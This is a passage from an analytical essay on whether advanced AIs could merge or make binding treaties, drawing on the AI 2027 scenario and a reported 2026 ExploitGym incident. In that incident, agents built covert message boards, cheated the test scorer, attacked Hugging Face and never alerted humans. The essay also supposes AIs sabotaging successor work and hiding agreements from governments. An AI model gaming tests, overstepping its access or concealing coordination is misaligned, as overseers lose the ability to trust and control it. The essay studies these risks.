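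Unequal power doesn't rule out a deal, because the weaker AI might still be able to harm the stronger one, for example by persuading China to bomb American data centers. Gatlen estimates a chance of about 70% that the weaker AI has enough influence to make Agent-5, the stronger one, prefer a contract to competing, if negotiating took no time or resources. If the successor were readable code, the weaker AI could also use a proof checker to verify it without matching its rival's skill. Gatlen's other main objection, that AIs would fear their own successors, is harder to answer.

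### When an AI can't align its own successor

In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 takes about a month to build Agent-5 and give it the goal of serving Agent-4. Gatlen's intuitive estimates are a 7% chance that Agent-5 would be aligned well enough after a month and a 21% chance that Agent-4 would believe it was. An AI that doubted it could align its replacement might stall or quietly sabotage the work until competition forced it to continue.

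Giving a successor compromise goals looks even harder than giving it A's own. If A can't build an AI with A's goals, it lacks the general ability to give an AI whatever goals it chooses, which building a joint successor seems to require. A can also get an agent that shares its goals by copying itself, but A and its rival can't get a joint successor that way, because no existing AI has the compromise goals. Gatlen thinks it about 90% likely that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract its own values and transplant them with over 99% accuracy.

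We can calculate how reliable alignment must be for a merger to give both parents at least as good a chance as war. Let q be the probability that the successor gets the agreed goals, and suppose that neither parent gets anything if it doesn't. In the paperclip example, a lottery that chooses paperclips with probability r gives A a chance of 0.96 × r × q and B a chance of 0.90 × (1 − r) × q. War would give A a chance of 0.48 and B a chance of 0.27. To match those chances, r must be at least 0.5/q and at most 1 − 0.3/q. Both conditions can hold only if q is at least 0.8.

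The parents would accept more risk to avoid a worse war. Gatlen imagines one that Agent-5 has a 40% chance of winning and its rival a 10% chance, with a 50% chance that both are destroyed. If a correctly aligned successor always succeeded, a merger could benefit both whenever q was above 0.5. A q of 0.07 would be far too low in either case.

But this calculation assumes that the parents could otherwise stay as they are. If competition forces each parent to build a stronger successor of its own, each also risks misaligning that successor, which reduces its prospects in a war. In the paperclip example, the joint successor then needs to be only 80% as reliable as the private ones for merging to be worthwhile. Merging might even make alignment safer if agreeing to stop racing gave the rivals more time to work on it.

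The parents could also give the new agent a simpler job. An agent that counts missiles and guards a border doesn't need to share anyone's values, so the parents might be able to build it even if they couldn't align a successor to themselves. Gatlen's objection is therefore much stronger against a full merger than against a treaty with a limited enforcement agent.

Gatlen suggests that the AIs might prefer a form of Russian roulette. They would delete Agent-5 with probability 20% and its rival with probability 80%, and the survivor would take control. Each would be twice as likely to win as in a war, and the survivor would keep the goals it already had. But this is essentially Dai's die roll, and Gatlen acknowledges that it has the same enforcement problem.

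### How current AI agents coordinate

An incident in July 2026 shows how far AI agents can already coordinate without permission. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an AI has to break into a program through one specified flaw. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but some discovered that they could leave messages for each other in folder names on a shared server. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Much of this effort went into cheating the test's automated scorer. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mostly to try to learn how the scorer worked.

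The agents invented their own rules, such as posting HOLD to make others wait or VETO to stop a plan. When a shared file disappeared and its owner didn't respond, another agent announced a countdown, waited for a veto and then uploaded a backup. The owner later thanked it. In a less successful case, an agent proposed something riskier, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead. After an agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, which proves who made a promise but doesn't enforce it. At least 19 agents published keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages by July 13.

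One agent, KAM1196A, promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task, then tried to delay. After another agent urged it to "please honor commit", KAM1196A apparently ran the experiment, reasoning partly that this was fair. But it already believed that an earlier mistake had damaged its chance of passing, so it had less to lose by keeping the promise than an agent that could still win.

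None of this tests whether rivals with different goals could bind themselves to an agreement. About 95% of the agents were copies of one model, and most shared the goal of fooling the scorer. An OpenAI researcher noted that the agents' training had included collaboration in some cases. Nobody had to hand resources to a competitor, and the agents enforced promises only through persuasion and pressure. Wijk and colleagues saw little free-riding, but real rivals would have much more reason to try it. The researchers also relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the transcripts, and those agents made mistakes.

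The incident is more informative about whether humans would notice AIs getting better at coordinating. Agents had used unauthorized message boards in training since May, and an outage that agents caused on July 4 led to a security investigation. OpenAI switched to a new server, then restarted its tests on July 7, and by the next day agents had created new boards. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent did so. People might therefore miss a gradual change if they relied on the AIs to report it.

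### Who is left out of the deal

A joint successor gives weight only to its parents' goals. Outsiders benefit only if A or B cares about them, or if they can threaten the deal and win a concession. A merger can also weaken outsiders' bargaining position. If A and B each control 40% of the world's resources and C controls 20%, A and B each have a reason to compete for C's help. If they merge, C faces a single agent that controls 80%.

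Humans could be in C's position. Hanson compared living among far more capable robots to retiring in a foreign country. Retirees mainly need the locals to be law-abiding and respect their property, so he hoped robots would keep the peace with humans under the same laws they used among themselves. Dai objected that merged AIs wouldn't need laws to keep the peace with each other, so trying to preserve today's legal institutions would probably be futile.

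AIs that stayed separate would still need rules, but the rules might not protect humans. European powers divided much of the world among themselves while often fighting each other, and the people they colonized had little say. Spanish conquistadors even fought each other during their conquests. Preventing AIs from merging therefore wouldn't be enough to keep humans safe.

In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their host governments about the arms treaty but hide the agreement to divide space. Many leaders accept Consensus-1 because they think the treaty is narrower than it is, can't check what the AIs have built, and see few alternatives to war. The governments of China and other authoritarian countries later fall, and countries join a world government led by the United States. Humanity avoids a devastating war but keeps only the quarter of space that Elara-3 negotiated for the United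 States and its allies.
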